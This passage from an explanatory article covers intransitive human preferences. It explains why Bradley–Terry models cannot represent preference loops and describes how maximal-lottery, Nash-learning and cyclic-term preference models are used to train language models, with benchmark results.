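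All such models lack Bradley–Terry's guarantee of a concave log-likelihood. A concave log-likelihood has no false peaks, so a computer that keeps moving uphill will reach the best fit. Makhijani and Ugander prove that no model that computes choice probabilities from each option's own parameters can both represent loops and keep this guarantee.

The reason takes only a few lines. Let λ_A, λ_B and λ_C be the options' parameters, and let f(λ_A, λ_B) be the probability of choosing A over B. Suppose f is above 1/2 for A over B, B over C and C over A, and suppose ln f is concave. A concave function's value at the average of several points is at least the average of its values at those points. If m is the average of λ_A, λ_B and λ_C, then averaging the three pairs gives the pair (m, m), so

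ln f(m, m) ≥ [ln f(λ_A, λ_B) + ln f(λ_B, λ_C) + ln f(λ_C, λ_A)] / 3 > ln(1/2).

But f(m, m) is the probability of choosing an option over an equally good one, which has to be 1/2, so the two assumptions contradict each other. Without concavity, fitting may stop at a local maximum that isn't the global one, and two analysts who start from different guesses may get different answers.

Makhijani and Ugander state the result for any parametric model, but their proof doesn't cover models with parameters for pairs. If an analyst adds a separate cyclic term to the Bradley–Terry log odds of each pair, the log-likelihood stays concave, as in ordinary logistic regression. The difficulty is the number of parameters, which Okahara and colleagues handle with a prior distribution that shrinks the cyclic terms towards zero unless the data clearly support them. They also let known features of each pair explain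 part of the loops. Singh and Davidov look for the smallest set of three-option loops that accounts for the cyclic component, though there may be more than one such set.

Okahara and colleagues also replace the usual ranking with two summaries that still make sense when choices loop. One sorts the options into ranked blocks, dividing them only as finely as the evidence allows. The other is a diagram with an arrow for each pair in which the data support a clear winner. With enough data, the running example should give a single block of three options and three arrows in a circle, a loop that an analyst would hide by reporting only that B came first.

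### Training language models without a single utility

For language models, concavity matters much less, because training a neural network is not a concave problem even under Bradley–Terry. The choice of method matters more, because training can turn a small gap in reward into a large difference in behaviour. Halpern and colleagues give the standard formula for the ideal result of training on a reward r:

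new probability of an answer ∝ old probability · e^(β·r),

where β sets how hard the training pushes. Suppose A, B and C are three answers to a prompt, the model starts by giving each equally often, and β is 10. With the Bradley–Terry rewards from the example, the trained model gives B 97% of the time, although people prefer A to B in 60% of comparisons.

Nash learning from human feedback, which Rémi Munos and colleagues introduced in 2023, aims for a model whose answers people prefer at least half the time to those of any other model. It does not compute a reward. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) identifies this target with the maximal lottery, another name for the unbeaten lottery. In the example, the ideal model would answer A 73% of the time, B 9% and C 18%, though developers usually add a penalty that keeps the model close to its starting point.

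One way to find such a lottery is to have two copies of a learning algorithm compete to produce options that beat the other's. Dudík and colleagues used this approach, called sparring, years before anyone applied it to chatbots. Many recent methods for training language models are similar. The model writes several answers, a separate preference model predicts which people would prefer, and training makes the winning answers more likely.

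*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) tested the idea on a simulated population whose preferences among three colours form a loop. A language model trained towards the maximal lottery ended up naming each colour about 33% of the time. If the three majorities are equally large and every pair comes up equally often, Bradley–Terry gives the colours equal rewards. By the formula above, a model trained on those rewards would keep its original probabilities, so one that began by naming the same colour 80% of the time would continue to do so. The experiment shows that the method can find the lottery in a case with a known answer, but choosing among three colours is much simpler than generating open-ended text.

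The preference model must also be able to represent loops. A model that processes two answers together can do this, but ranking 100 answers then takes 4,950 comparisons. The General Preference Model processes each answer once and turns it into a list of numbers. In the simplest version, each answer becomes a point on a circle and beats every answer in the half-circle ahead of it. Three evenly spaced points therefore form a loop, but no fourth point can beat all three, because no half-circle contains them all. This version could represent three good answers that loop because of their style, but not those three together with a fourth that is plainly better.

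Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity*, prove that longer lists of numbers help, but that for any fixed length some loops still leave no room for an answer that beats everything in them. Their solution is to add an ordinary reward:

log odds = r(A) − r(B) + cyclic term for A and B.

A clearly better answer can then have a high r, while the cyclic term describes the loop among the other answers. The language model trains against this preference model by self-play, relying mostly on the reward at first and on the cyclic term later.

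With Gemma-2B-it, a small Google model, as the base of the preference model, this combination scored 1.23% higher than earlier preference models on RewardBench 2, which tests how well such models pick the better answer. The language models trained with it reached win rates of 44.75% on AlpacaEval 2.0 and 46.8% on Arena-Hard, two benchmarks on which another language model judges the answers. Huang and colleagues report that the same kind of self-play did significantly worse with Bradley–Terry or the General Preference Model.

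These gains are weak evidence that human preferences loop. The combined model has more parameters than Bradley–Terry, which might explain the gains without any loops. It did especially well on the ties section of RewardBench 2, where several answers are about equally good, but ties aren't loops. The more direct evidence comes from Huang and colleagues' synthetic data, which mixed a consistent order with loops. Their model learned it faster and more accurately than the General Preference Model did. The cyclic component may be much smaller in human votes. Xing found only a slight one in Chatbot Arena, although those votes compare language models across many prompts, and loops could be more common among answers to a single prompt.
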